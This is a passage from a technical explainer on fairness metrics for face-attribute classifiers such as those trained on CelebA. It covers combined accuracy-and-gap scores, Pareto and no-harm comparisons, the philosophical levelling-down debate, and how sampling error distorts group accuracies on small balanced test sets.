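The mean accuracy and all three gaps are identical, under either formula for the gender and age gaps. Yet the third classifier is less accurate only on images that conflict with both correlations, while the first is no less accurate on these than on images that conflict with one. The metrics miss this difference because the four accuracies can vary independently, and the mean and the gender and age gaps give only three constraints on them. The joint gap adds no information because it is the sum of the other two.

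Worst-intersection accuracy distinguishes the three classifiers, and it is the only one of these summaries that gives a lower bound on accuracy across the intersections. But it does not show whether gender or age is responsible, and as Alavi's bird photographs illustrate, it can improve while another group gets worse. Alavi recommends reporting every group. For two binary attributes, the four cell accuracies take up no more room in a table than a mean and three gaps, and a reader can calculate all the gaps from them. The eight subgroup accuracies would be better still, because they also show which class and which people the errors affect.

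## Combining accuracy and gaps in one score

The model with the highest accuracy often isn't the one with the smallest gap. In an age experiment by Paul and colleagues, a network learned to tell young people from old using a training set with no older women. Separate thresholds for women and men nearly closed the gender gap, but the paper's own method, TARA with filtering, had higher overall accuracy. A researcher comparing methods, or a developer choosing one of fifty trained versions of a model, needs a rule for weighing the two results. The usual rule is a formula that combines accuracy and the gap into a single number, and every such formula implies a view of how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth.

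### The Conjunctive Accuracy Improvement

Paul and colleagues proposed a weighted sum, the Conjunctive Accuracy Improvement (CAI), which compares a debiased model *d* with a baseline *b*:

$$\text{CAI}_\alpha = \alpha\,(\text{gap}_b - \text{gap}_d) + (1-\alpha)\,(\text{acc}_d - \text{acc}_b)$$

The first term is the fall in the accuracy gap and the second is the rise in overall accuracy. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the first counts relative to the second. At α = 0.5, reducing the gap by one point counts as much as raising accuracy by one point, and at α = 0.75 it counts as much as raising accuracy by three. Paul and colleagues report both values as illustrations. They write that ethicists and policymakers should have a say in choosing α, and leave guidance on the choice to future work.

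Their adversarial method, for example, cut the gender gap by 7.7 points, from 21.7 to 14.0, and raised accuracy by 4.2 points, from 69.1% to 73.3%. Its score is therefore 5.95 at α = 0.5 and 6.83 at α = 0.75. The table compares the published scores with scores recalculated from the published accuracies and gaps.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap | α = 0.5, published | α = 0.5, recalculated | α = 0.75, published | α = 0.75, recalculated |
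|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 21.7 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| Separate thresholds | 70.0% | 0.7 | 10.0 | 10.95 | 15.5 | 15.98 |
| Adversarial training | 73.3% | 14.0 | 5.9 | 5.95 | 6.8 | 6.83 |
| Generated images | 69.9% | 13.1 | 4.7 | 4.70 | 6.6 | 6.65 |
| TARA | 72.1% | 18.4 | 3.2 | 3.15 | 3.2 | 3.22 |
| TARA with filtering | 73.7% | 11.8 | 7.3 | 7.25 | 8.5 | 8.58 |

The published scores for separate thresholds do not match the other entries in their row. The gap fell by 21.0 points and accuracy rose by 0.9, which should give scores of 10.95 and 15.98. Counting the 0.9-point rise as a fall reproduces both published scores to within rounding, so a sign error is a likely explanation. The reported gap of 0.7 points is also inconsistent with the row's accuracies. The test set contains equal numbers of women and men, so accuracies of 70.0% overall and 69.3% for women would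 imply a gap of 1.4 points. Separate thresholds have the highest score on any of these readings, but they also had validation data that the other methods lacked.

### What the weight rewards

The formula is easier to judge when written in terms of the two groups. Let ΔL be the change in accuracy for the group that the baseline serves worse, and ΔH the change for the group it serves better. If the groups are the same size and the same group stays ahead, then

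$$\text{CAI}_\alpha = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\Delta L + \frac{1-3\alpha}{2}\,\Delta H$$

At α = 0, both groups count equally and the score is the change in average accuracy. As α rises towards one third, the worse-served group counts for more and the better-served group for less. At one third, the better-served group has no weight, and the score is two thirds of the change in worst-group accuracy. Above one third, the better-served group's weight is negative, so a model can raise its score by making more mistakes on that group. On CelebA's official test set, which has more women than men, the weight reaches zero when α is about 0.28 if the baseline is more accurate for men and 0.38 if it is more accurate for women.

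Both values that Paul and colleagues use are above the turning point. At α = 0.75, the score is 0.875ΔL − 0.625ΔH, so it rises even when both groups lose accuracy, provided the better-served group loses more than 1.4 times as much as the other. At α = 0.5, it has to lose more than three times as much. Two invented methods show the effect:

| | Men | Women | Accuracy | Gap | CAI, α = 0.5 | CAI, α = 0.75 |
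|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Method A | 80% | 78% | 79% | 2 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Method B | 90% | 82% | 86% | 8 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

Method A lowers accuracy for every group, yet both its scores are positive. At α = 0.75, it also scores higher than Method B, which raises accuracy for women without lowering it for men.

With real models, the combined score has been positive even when accuracy fell for both groups. When Paul and colleagues used skin colour as the protected attribute, TARA without filtering lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 63.5% for people with darker skin and from about 81.4% to 75.7% for people with lighter skin, yet its published score at α = 0.75 is +0.1. The reverse happened on a survey of technology workers, where the task was to predict who had sought treatment for a mental illness. Adding random noise during training raised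 accuracy by 2.9 points for women and about 6.3 points for men, but the score at α = 0.75 is −1.4.

A program that answered "young" for every photograph would be right on 50% of women and 50% of men in the balanced test set of the age experiment. Its accuracy would be 19.1 points below the baseline, but its gap would be 21.7 points smaller. At α = 0.75 it would score 11.5, higher than every method in the table except separate thresholds.

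The ranking of the real methods also depends on α. Adversarial training scores higher than generated images up to α = 0.79 and lower above that. TARA with filtering beats separate thresholds if α is below 0.25. The performance measure also matters. Paul and colleagues define the same score for AUC, and there separate thresholds get exactly zero, because moving a threshold doesn't change the order of the images.

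A poor baseline inflates every score. The standard model in this experiment was trained on no images of older women, which left much room for improvement. TARA with filtering scored 7.25, but would have scored about zero against a baseline with 72% accuracy and a 10-point gap. Changing the baseline shifts all the scores in a table by the same amount, so the ranking of methods stays the same, but scores from papers with different baselines are not comparable.

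### Distance to the best observed results

Distance to the optimum (DTO) replaces the weighted sum with a distance. *Balancing out Bias* (2021), a paper on text classifiers, calculates it in three steps:

1. Subtract the gap from 1 to get a fairness score.
2. Divide each method's accuracy and fairness by the best value that any method achieved on the dataset.
3. Take the straight-line distance from the resulting point to (1, 1), which represents an imaginary system that is best at both.

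A lower DTO is better. One adversarial method had an accuracy of 74.5%, compared with a best of 74.9%, and a fairness score of 81.5%, compared with a best of 92.9%. Its ratios to the best scores are 0.995 and 0.877, which give a DTO of 0.123, nearly all of it due to fairness. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) also uses DTO to decide when to stop training, and calls the target the utopia point.

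DTO has no α, but moving the utopia point can similarly shift the balance between accuracy and fairness. *Balancing the Scales: Reinforcement Learning for Fair Classification* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2024) skips the division in step 2 and measures distance to perfect accuracy and perfect fairness when choosing a stopping point, but to the best values observed when choosing other settings. These two targets can rank models differently when one of them levels down. Among the invented models above, the best observed values are 86% accuracy and a 2-point gap. Method A is 7.0 points from that target and standard training is 8.1 points away, so Method A scores better. From 100% accuracy and no gap, however, Method A is 21.1 points away and standard training is 18.0. As *Fair Enough* (2023) points out, moving the utopia point to (1, 1) favours methods with higher performance.

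Tan and colleagues leave the gap out and use the accuracies of the two groups as the axes:

$$\text{DTO} = \sqrt{(A_w^{*} - A_w)^2 + (A_m^{*} - A_m)^2}$$

The starred values are the highest accuracy that any candidate reached for women and the highest that any reached for men, usually in different models. With the target fixed, a loss for either group can only increase the distance, so levelling down earns no credit. Tan and colleagues use this version to choose among models with standard training, but it works for any set of candidates. In the age experiment, the best accuracy for women is 69.3% and the best for men is 81.3%:

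| Method | Women | Men | Shortfall, women | Shortfall, men | DTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARA with filtering | 67.8% | 79.6% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Adversarial training | 66.3% | 80.3% | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| TARA | 62.9% | 81.3% | 6.4 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Generated images | 63.4% | 76.5% | 5.9 | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| Standard training | 58.3% | 80.0% | 11.0 | 1.3 | 11.1 |
| Separate thresholds | 69.3% | 70.0% | 0 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

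Separate thresholds have the highest CAI at both published weights but tie with the untreated model for last place on DTO. The ten points that men lost improve the method's CAI and worsen its DTO.

The weakness of this version is that the ranking of two models can depend on a third. Suppose someone adds a classifier that is right on 90% of men and 50% of women. Nobody would choose this classifier, which is 19.3 points from the target, but it raises the target for men from 81.3% to 90%. Adversarial training is then 10.2 points from the target and TARA with filtering is 10.5, so the top two models swap places although neither has changed.

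### Comparing models without a weight

A Pareto comparison uses no weights or targets. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front. Choosing between two models on the front means trading a worse result on one measure for a better result on another, and the comparison provides no rule for making that trade.

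Some researchers draw the front by plotting overall accuracy against a gap, and others by plotting one group's accuracy against the other's. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, point out that both are called Pareto efficiency, and use only the comparison between groups. Whether levelling down is visible depends on the axes. The invented Method A is on the front for accuracy and gap because it has the smallest gap of the three models, but it is not on the front for men's and women's accuracy because standard training is better for both.

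In the age experiment, four models are on the Pareto front for women's and men's accuracy: separate thresholds, adversarial training and the two versions of TARA. Standard training and generated images are not, because adversarial training is more accurate than either for both genders. When the two measures are accuracy and the gap, only separate thresholds and TARA with filtering are on the front. One of those two has the best CAI at any weight between 0 and 1.

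A Pareto front gets harder to read as measures are added, which makes averaging them tempting. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2023) produced a Pareto set of CelebA models by training a ResNet-50 for accuracy and then adjusting its last layers for both accuracy and gender bias. They measured bias by comparing how often each combination of label and gender occurred in the model's predictions with how often it occurred in the data. To handle many attributes at once, they combined the results into weighted averages. Bias then fell for some attributes but rose for others, so they had to give each attribute its own final layers.

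### Fairness without harm

Tan and colleagues add a condition to the search for smaller gaps: no group may do worse than it would under standard training. If *R* is a model's average loss or error rate on a group, the condition is

$$R_g(\text{debiased model}) \le R_g(\text{standard model}) \quad \text{for every group } g$$

Their test has two stages. They train many standard models with different settings and choose the one with the lowest DTO on the two group accuracies. They then place each debiased model in one of four zones, according to what has happened to each group relative to that standard model:

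| Zone | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Model chosen within the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | gains | gains | smallest accuracy gap |
| Sub-optimal | loses | gains | smallest accuracy gap |
| Degradation | loses | loses | closest to the standard model |
| Unwanted | gains | loses | none |

For each debiasing method, they look for a model in the optimal zone, then in the sub-optimal zone, and accept one from the degradation zone only if the other two are empty. When choosing within the degradation zone, they ignore the gap, because random guessing would have the smallest gap.

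In their results on wavy hair, GapReg, a gap penalty, reduced the gender gap from 6.76 to 5.90 points and raised the equalized odds score from 81.9 to 93.9. The gap alone would misrepresent this result, because accuracy fell for both genders, from 83.8% to 83.2% for the worse-served one and from about 90.5% to 89.1% for the other. On these averages the method belongs in the degradation zone, but its CAI at α = 0.75 would be +0.4.

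The zones are strict, so a tiny difference can change how a method is classified. In the age experiment, adversarial training raised accuracy by 8.0 points for women and 0.3 for men, which puts it in the optimal zone. TARA with filtering gained 9.5 points for women but lost 0.4 for men, so it is sub-optimal. The published margin of error for overall accuracy is one point either way, and these results can't show that either method changed accuracy for men.

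"Without harm" also covers only the groups that someone checks, and Tan and colleagues check demographic groups. Suppose a new hair classifier gains one point on non-blond men and loses 20 points on blond men. On CelebA's official test set, it classifies about 75 more non-blond men correctly and 36 fewer blond men, so accuracy for men as a whole rises by half a point. If accuracy for women also rises a little, the classifier falls in the optimal zone, even though it is far worse on blond men, the group that researchers on this task worry about most.

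### The levelling-down objection

Zietlow and colleagues found that the fairness methods they tested on CelebA usually caused levelling down. They compared each method, including oversampling, adversarial training and gap penalties, with its own baseline and averaged the results over 13 target labels. When the groups were women and men, every existing method lowered accuracy for both.

Their explanation begins with memorisation, which also made Group DRO ineffective in its first test on blond hair. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, a gap penalty has almost nothing to correct. The gap that matters appears on new images, where the network generalises better for one gender than the other. A method that uses only training images cannot target that difference. It can still shrink the measured gap by making the classifier worse, since constant or random answers satisfy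 equalized odds perfectly.

Zietlow and colleagues generated extra training faces by blending existing faces that shared a target label. With 10,000 original training images and 32 target labels, average accuracy rose from 89.4% to 89.6% and accuracy for the worse-served gender rose from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in true-positive rate between genders widened from 23.2 to 24.7 points. They conclude that researchers should judge a model by its worst group's accuracy instead of a difference in error rates.

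Fairness methods don't always harm everyone. When they divided the images by target label as well as gender and gave the worst subgroup extra generated images, its accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. This is an ordinary trade-off, like the one Group DRO makes in classifying blond hair.

Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell, who also worked on the CelebA study, make a broader objection in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They argue that researchers who define fairness as a smaller gap have adopted strict egalitarianism by default, treating equality as the goal without arguing for it. They also object that reporting only a difference hides which groups were made worse off to reduce it.

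The objection comes from moral philosophy. In *Equality or priority*, Parfit (1991) argued that if equality is good in itself, then a world in which everyone is equally badly off must be better in one respect than a world in which some people are better off. Most people find that hard to accept. Parfit described an alternative, the priority view, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and that equality doesn't matter in itself. CAI with α between zero and one third resembles the priority view because it counts both groups but gives more weight to the worse-served one.

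### The egalitarian reply

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin defends the view that equality is valuable in itself. Temkin considers the objection in its harshest form, where half the population is blind and the question is whether blinding the other half would make things better in any way. Temkin replies that it would be better in one way, because it would remove an unfairness, but that it would still be terrible, because equality is one ideal among several and people's welfare can easily outweigh it.

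Temkin then attacks the premise the objection depends on, that one outcome cannot be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for somebody. Many people already reject this premise in other cases. For instance, they think it is bad if the wicked prosper more than the good, even when nobody would gain from a change. Anyone who agrees needs a further reason to say that unfairness between groups is bad only when removing it helps someone.

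Temkin notes that the appeal of Pareto comparisons rests largely on the same premise. The no-harm test is therefore less neutral than it looks, because it rules out in advance that a smaller gap could justify a loss for the better-served group.

Even if we accept the reply, we still have to decide how much weight to give equality. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that, on one way of measuring inequality, the objection limits equality to a very small weight, even for people who also value welfare. CAI raises a similar problem. Someone may value equality and still think that making a classifier worse for men without helping women is never an improvement overall. If the two groups are the same size, that person has to set α at one third or lower.

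Equality can also matter for reasons that have little to do with how benefits are distributed. Kong (2025) observes in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* that most fairness research assumes a distributive ideal, and adds a relational one, which concerns whether people relate to one another as equals. Suppose the face-recognition gates at an airport keep rejecting dark-skinned travellers, who then have to wait for a manual check in front of everyone else. Closing the gates would slow the queue for everyone, but it would stop singling out one group, and that could be worth the delay. It is hard to think of a comparable reason to label hair colour less accurately.

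The egalitarian reply therefore supports levelling down only in some uses, and never when it goes unnoticed. Someone who thinks a smaller gap is worth lower accuracy for one group can say so and report how much accuracy that group loses.

### What a single score leaves out

A CAI of 3 at α = 0.5 could mean that accuracy rose by 4 points for women and stayed the same for men, or that it stayed the same for women and fell by 12 points for men. Readers need the group accuracies to tell which happened.

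A group's accuracy can also hide differences between its subgroups. In the age experiment, a method could raise accuracy for women by improving on either young or older women, but only improvement on older women would address the bias the experiment created.

If a paper reports the number of test images in each subgroup and the accuracy of the baseline and every debiased model on that subgroup, a reader can calculate CAI with any α, DTO with any target, and the no-harm zone for any grouping of those subgroups. For example, a reader who thinks α should be 0.2 can re-rank methods that the paper ranked with α = 0.75.

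## Sampling error on small balanced test sets

A group's measured accuracy is an estimate from a limited set of photographs, and another set of the same kind would give a slightly different result. CAI, distance to the optimum and the no-harm zones do not account for this variation, which is called sampling error. It is largest for small groups, and a balanced test set has the same number of images from each subgroup, so every subgroup is as small as the rarest one.

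### How researchers build a balanced test set

Researchers usually balance a test set by discarding images. They count the images in each subgroup, then draw the same number from each at random, up to the size of the smallest. The smallest subgroup in CelebA's official test set is the 180 blond men, so balancing on hair color and gender leaves at most 720 of the 19,962 images, or about 4%.

The reduced CelebA of Yazdan Parast and colleagues is smaller still, with 100 test images per subgroup. They say they reduced the dataset because they wanted two rare subgroups in training instead of one, and because running all of CelebA through the CLIP model would have taken a lot of computation. The test set of Paul and colleagues is much larger, with 1,000 images for each combination of age, gender and skin colour. This used most of the available photographs of older women with darker skin, of which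 they count only 1,380.

The main benefit of balancing is that no subgroup dominates the average, so a classifier that always answers "non-blond" no longer scores well. Balancing also makes good use of a fixed budget for collecting and labeling photographs, since 720 photographs drawn in CelebA's proportions would include only six or seven blond men.

Apart from the lost images, the drawback of a balanced test set is that no user will meet its mix of people. The invented classifier is right on 98% of non-blond men and 82% of blond men. In a balanced set with 100 images per subgroup, it labels 84 men blond, and 82 of them are. In the official test set, it labels about 298 men blond, but only about 148 of them are, because non-blond men outnumber blond men by 42 to 1. The balanced test does not show that half of these labels would be wrong in ordinary use.

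### The standard error of an accuracy and of a gap

Suppose a classifier would be right on a share *p* of an unlimited supply of images from one subgroup. This share is its true accuracy. Score each test image 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The scores have mean *p* and variance

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p(1-p)$$

If the images are independent, their variances add, so the number of right answers among *n* images has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the number by *n* gives the measured accuracy *a* and divides the variance by *n*². The standard error is the square root of the result:

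$$\text{SE}(a) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Since *p* is unknown, researchers substitute the measured accuracy. In large samples, the measured accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy about 95% of the time, so the 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors.

For a gap between two groups with different images, the two variances add:

$$\text{SE}(a_1 - a_2) = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

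The table gives 95% margins, in percentage points, when the true accuracy is 85%.

| Images in each group | Margin for one accuracy | Margin for the gap between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| 180 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 2,480 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The margin of error for the gap between two groups is larger than either group's margin but smaller than the sum of the two margins. The two groups' intervals can therefore overlap even when the gap exceeds its margin of error. With 100 images per group, accuracies of 80% and 92% have overlapping intervals, but the 12-point gap has a margin of only 9.5 points.

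The relevant group size depends on the measure. With 100 images per subgroup, the accuracy gap compares 200 women with 200 men, so its margin is 7.0 points at 85% accuracy. The true-positive-rate gap compares only 100 blond women with 100 blond men, so its margin is 9.9 points.

A small test set is enough to detect a large effect. On their reduced CelebA, Yazdan Parast and colleagues used features from CLIP to raise worst-group accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. If the same subgroup was the worst both times and the two results are treated as independent, the 31-point rise has a margin of error of about 12.5 points. A further rise from 81% to 85% would have a margin of about 10 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

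Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. At 85% accuracy, a margin of one percentage point would require about 4,900 photographs of blond men, but CelebA has only 1,749 across its training, validation and test sets. These margins also assume a single trained model and correct labels. Retraining adds variation, and label errors do not average out as the test set grows.

### Intervals for small groups

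Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the 95% normal interval, which relies on the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve, but the approximation is poor for small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 questions per test, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They studied language model tests, but the calculation is the same for any test that scores answers as right or wrong.

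The Wilson interval deals with most of the problem. It contains every value of *p* that would put the measured accuracy within 1.96 standard errors, calculating each standard error from that *p* instead of from the measured accuracy. Solving for the two end points gives

$$\frac{a + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{a(1-a)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The two methods differ most when accuracy is near 100%:

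| Right answers out of 100 | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 78.0% to 92.0% | 76.7% to 90.7% |
| 98 | 95.3% to 100.7% | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| 100 | 100% to 100% | 96.3% to 100% |

The normal interval for 98 right answers out of 100 extends above 100% accuracy, and the interval for 100 out of 100 implies that the classifier can never make a mistake. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. According to *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021), it performs surprisingly well even for quite small samples.

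Bootstrapping is a more general method that also works for measures without a simple formula, such as AUC. A program draws *n* images from the test set with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the measure. It repeats this thousands of times and uses the middle 95% of results as the interval. Bootstrapping can't make up for a small sample, however. If all 100 answers are right, every resample is also perfect and the interval has zero width. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, both bootstrap and normal intervals were too narrow for small samples.

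They recommend Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian calculation. The Bayesian version starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. After the test, each group's accuracy has a beta distribution whose parameters are one plus the number of right answers and one plus the number of wrong ones. To assess a gap, a program repeatedly draws an accuracy at random from each group's distribution and subtracts one from the other. The share of draws with a difference above five points estimates the probability that the true gap exceeds five points.

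### Why minima come out too low and gaps too high

A single measured accuracy is about as likely to be too high as too low, but the lowest of several tends to be too low. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 85% on each of four subgroups, and the test set has 100 images of each. The standard error for each subgroup is 3.57 points, and the lowest of four independent normal results is on average 1.03 standard errors below the mean. The expected measured worst-group accuracy is therefore about 81.3%, even though the true accuracy is the same for every group.

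Absolute gaps have the opposite problem. If two groups are equal, the signed gap averages zero over many test sets, but the absolute gap counts a five-point lead for either group as five. Its expected value is

$$E\,|a_1 - a_2| = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\text{SE}(a_1 - a_2) \approx 0.80 \times 5.05 \approx 4.0 \text{ points}$$

for two groups of 100 at 85% accuracy. Both distortions grow with the number of groups, even if each keeps its 100 images:

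| Equal groups of 100 | True accuracy of each | Expected minimum | Expected highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 83.0% | 4.0 points |
| 4 | 85% | 81.3% | 7.4 points |
| 8 | 85% | 79.9% | 10.2 points |
| 16 | 85% | 78.7% | 12.6 points |

Splitting a test set into more groups also makes each group smaller. Dividing the same 400 images into eight groups of 50 would give an expected minimum of about 78% and an expected gap of about 14 points. An analysis by gender, age and hair can therefore appear to show unfairness that was absent from an analysis by gender and hair, even when the larger gap is due only to sampling error.

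The distortion is smaller when the groups' true accuracies differ. With standard training, accuracy on blond men is often so far below the rest that they are the worst group in almost any sample, so the minimum is a nearly unbiased estimate of worst-group accuracy. After successful debiasing, the four accuracies are close together, and the minimum comes out too low. Comparing the minimum before and after debiasing therefore understates the improvement, by up to 3.7 points with 100 images per subgroup at 85% accuracy.

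Sampling error also inflates absolute gaps. With two groups of 100 images, the measured absolute gap averages 10.1 points when the true gap is 10, 5.9 when it is 5, and 4.0 when there is none. A method that removed a 10-point gap entirely would therefore appear, on average, to remove only about six points. A signed gap doesn't have this bias, which is another reason to report the sign.

### Published corrections

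Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising differences among groups, including the highest accuracy minus the lowest, their ratio, and the variance. All six came out too high in simulations. Only the variance has a simple correction. If *K* groups have measured accuracies $a_k$ with standard errors $\sigma_k$, then

$$E[\text{variance of the } a_k] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2$$

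The correction subtracts the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured group accuracies and replaces a negative result with zero. For example, suppose four groups of 100 images each have measured accuracies of 88%, 86%, 84% and 78%. Their variance is 18.7 squared points and the average squared standard error is 13.3, so chance accounts for most of the variance. Subtracting leaves 5.4, which lowers the standard deviation from 4.3 points to 2.3.

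With two groups, the formula reduces to a correction for the gap itself:

$$\text{corrected gap}^2 = (a_1 - a_2)^2 - \text{SE}(a_1 - a_2)^2$$

A bootstrap interval for the variance needs a further correction. A resampled test set contains the chance differences of the original sample plus new ones from the resampling, so its sampling variance is almost double. Lum and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with 100 groups of equal true accuracy. The 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even with the ordinary correction applied to each resample. After subtracting both sources of noise, the intervals contained the true variance in more than 99% of simulations, and in 93% to 95% when the groups' true accuracies differed.

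The correction changed the conclusion on real data too. On a census dataset where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the uncorrected intervals indicated differences in true-positive rate between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero. The smallest of the eight age groups made up 0.1% of the test set.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, account for sampling error when testing whether a subgroup gets positive answers at a different rate from everyone else. They use a normal approximation when there are at least 30 positive and 30 negative answers both inside and outside the subgroup, and a Bayesian calculation otherwise. They also calculate how large a group must be for any result to show a significant disadvantage. If 90% of the population gets a negative answer, a group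 needs at least 35 members to show a significant difference, even if all of them get negative answers. An audit of how often a classifier answers "blond" is close to this case, because most people in CelebA are not blond.

A yes-or-no test doesn't show how large a gap is. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes the significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. A gap of 12 points with a margin of 9 has an excess of 3, while a gap of 5 with the same margin has an excess of zero because its interval includes zero. The overall score averages the excess over all subgroups, so gaps that chance could explain add nothing to it.

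An excess of zero can mean that a classifier is fair or that the test was too small to tell. Someone who wants a low score could therefore get one by testing fewer people. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) discusses this incentive and reports that fairness metrics built on hypothesis tests can be designed to encourage gathering more data. One such design treats a classifier as unfair unless the whole interval lies within a stated tolerance, such as five points either way, so more data makes it easier for a fair classifier to pass.

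### A ten-point improvement on 400 retinal images

The abstract of TARA reports that the method cut an accuracy gap from 10.5 to 0.5 points in detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The test set had 100 images for each combination of disease status and race, as estimated by a clinician, so each racial group had 200 images. The margins Paul and colleagues give for the gaps match the standard-error formula.

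| | Standard training | TARA with filtering | Change | Margin of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Black patients | 66.5% | 78.5% | +12.0 | 8.7 |
| Accuracy, other patients | 77.0% | 79.0% | +2.0 | 8.1 |
| Overall accuracy | 71.8% | 78.8% | +7.0 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy gap | 10.5 (margin 8.8) | 0.5 (margin 8.0) | −10.0 | 11.9 |

The accuracies for other patients and the last column are calculated from the published results. If the two gaps are independent estimates, the margin of error for the change is the square root of 8.8² + 8.0², or about 11.9 points. The true reduction could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 22 points, so this test does not establish that TARA narrowed the gap. Both models classified the same images, so a paired test could give a smaller margin, but it would require the results for each image.

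The final gap of 0.5 points is less certain than it looks. A classifier with no true gap would show a gap this small in only about one test in seven. The Bayesian calculation still gives a probability of about 22% that the true gap exceeds five points in either direction. Correcting for two groups reduces the gaps from 10.5 and 0.5 points to 9.5 and zero. The significant excess, calculated with the printed margins, falls from 1.7 to zero.

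Accuracy for Black patients rose by more than its margin of error, and so did overall accuracy. A cautious summary is that TARA improved the classifier for Black patients, for whom it had been less accurate, and may have narrowed the gap.

Paul and colleagues also tested the same two models on a separate set with 600 images per category, grouping patients by a skin-tone measure computed from the image instead of by estimated race. The gap fell from 3.5 ± 3.7 points to 0.16 ± 3.3, so this larger test doesn't clearly show that the standard model had a gap. This doesn't contradict the result for race, because the groups are different, but it doesn't independently support a ten-point improvement. The test does confirm the gain in overall accuracy, from 70.0% to 77.5%.

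### Using other groups to improve an estimate

When a group is very small, accuracy measured only on its own images may be unreliable. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and only six were Hispanic women over 80. Almost half of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients. Researchers often leave out such groups or merge them into "other", which hides any problem a model has with them.

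An alternative is to combine a group's result with information from the rest. The simplest version, called shrinkage, moves each measured accuracy towards the overall mean:

$$\text{estimate} = w \cdot a_{\text{group}} + (1-w)\cdot a_{\text{overall}}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

Here τ is the typical size of the true differences between groups. Suppose τ is 5 points, the overall accuracy is 85% and a group scores 70%. If the group has 25 images, *w* is about 0.33 and the estimate is 80%. With 180 images, *w* is 0.78 and the estimate is 73%, because the group's own result is more reliable when it comes from more images.

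Herlihy and colleagues replace the overall mean with a regression. Their model predicts a group's performance from its attributes, so an estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can use results for women, for Hispanic patients and for people over 80. It also has terms for every combination of attributes, with a penalty that keeps these terms small unless the data support them. On two real datasets and several partly simulated ones, the estimates were more accurate than those from simple shrinkage and considerably more accurate than separate calculations for each group, especially for small groups.

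Pooling can hide the failures that a subgroup analysis is meant to find. Suppose a hair classifier is right on 97% of non-blond women, 99% of non-blond men, 85% of blond women and 40% of blond men. A pooling model that added an effect of gender to an effect of hair, and relied on the three large groups, would predict 99 + 85 − 97 = 87% for blond men. With 180 images of blond men, the measured 40% is strong enough to override that prediction in a model that lets the effect of hair differ by gender. With six images, it might not be. A pooled estimate is therefore most useful when reported with the raw accuracy and the number of images. The usual hair task also has only four subgroups, which leaves little to pool.

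### Several photographs of the same person

The standard-error formula assumes that the images are independent. CelebA has about twenty photographs per person, and a classifier that misclassifies one photograph of a blond man is likely to misclassify another photograph of him, since his face is the same and his hair may be too. The second photograph therefore adds less information than a photograph of someone else would.

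If each person appears in *m* images, and ρ is the correlation between the results on two images of the same person, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the 180 test images of blond men show 60 men, three times each. If the correlation ρ is zero, the images give the precision of 180 independent images, and the margin of error at 85% accuracy is 5.2 points. If ρ is 0.5, they give the precision of only 90, and the margin rises to 7.4 points. If the classifier always gets either all or none of a man's photographs right, ρ is 1 and the margin is 9.0 points. This example is invented, but CelebA records who is in each photograph, so a researcher can count the people and estimate the correlation.

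A test set with many images can still have a large sampling error if the images show few people. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) compares how image-editing programs treat different groups. Its group of old people from CelebSET, another celebrity dataset, has 41 photographs of only eight people. If ρ were 0.5, these would be worth about 13 independent photographs. Its group from CelebA is much better, with 136 photographs of 116 old people.

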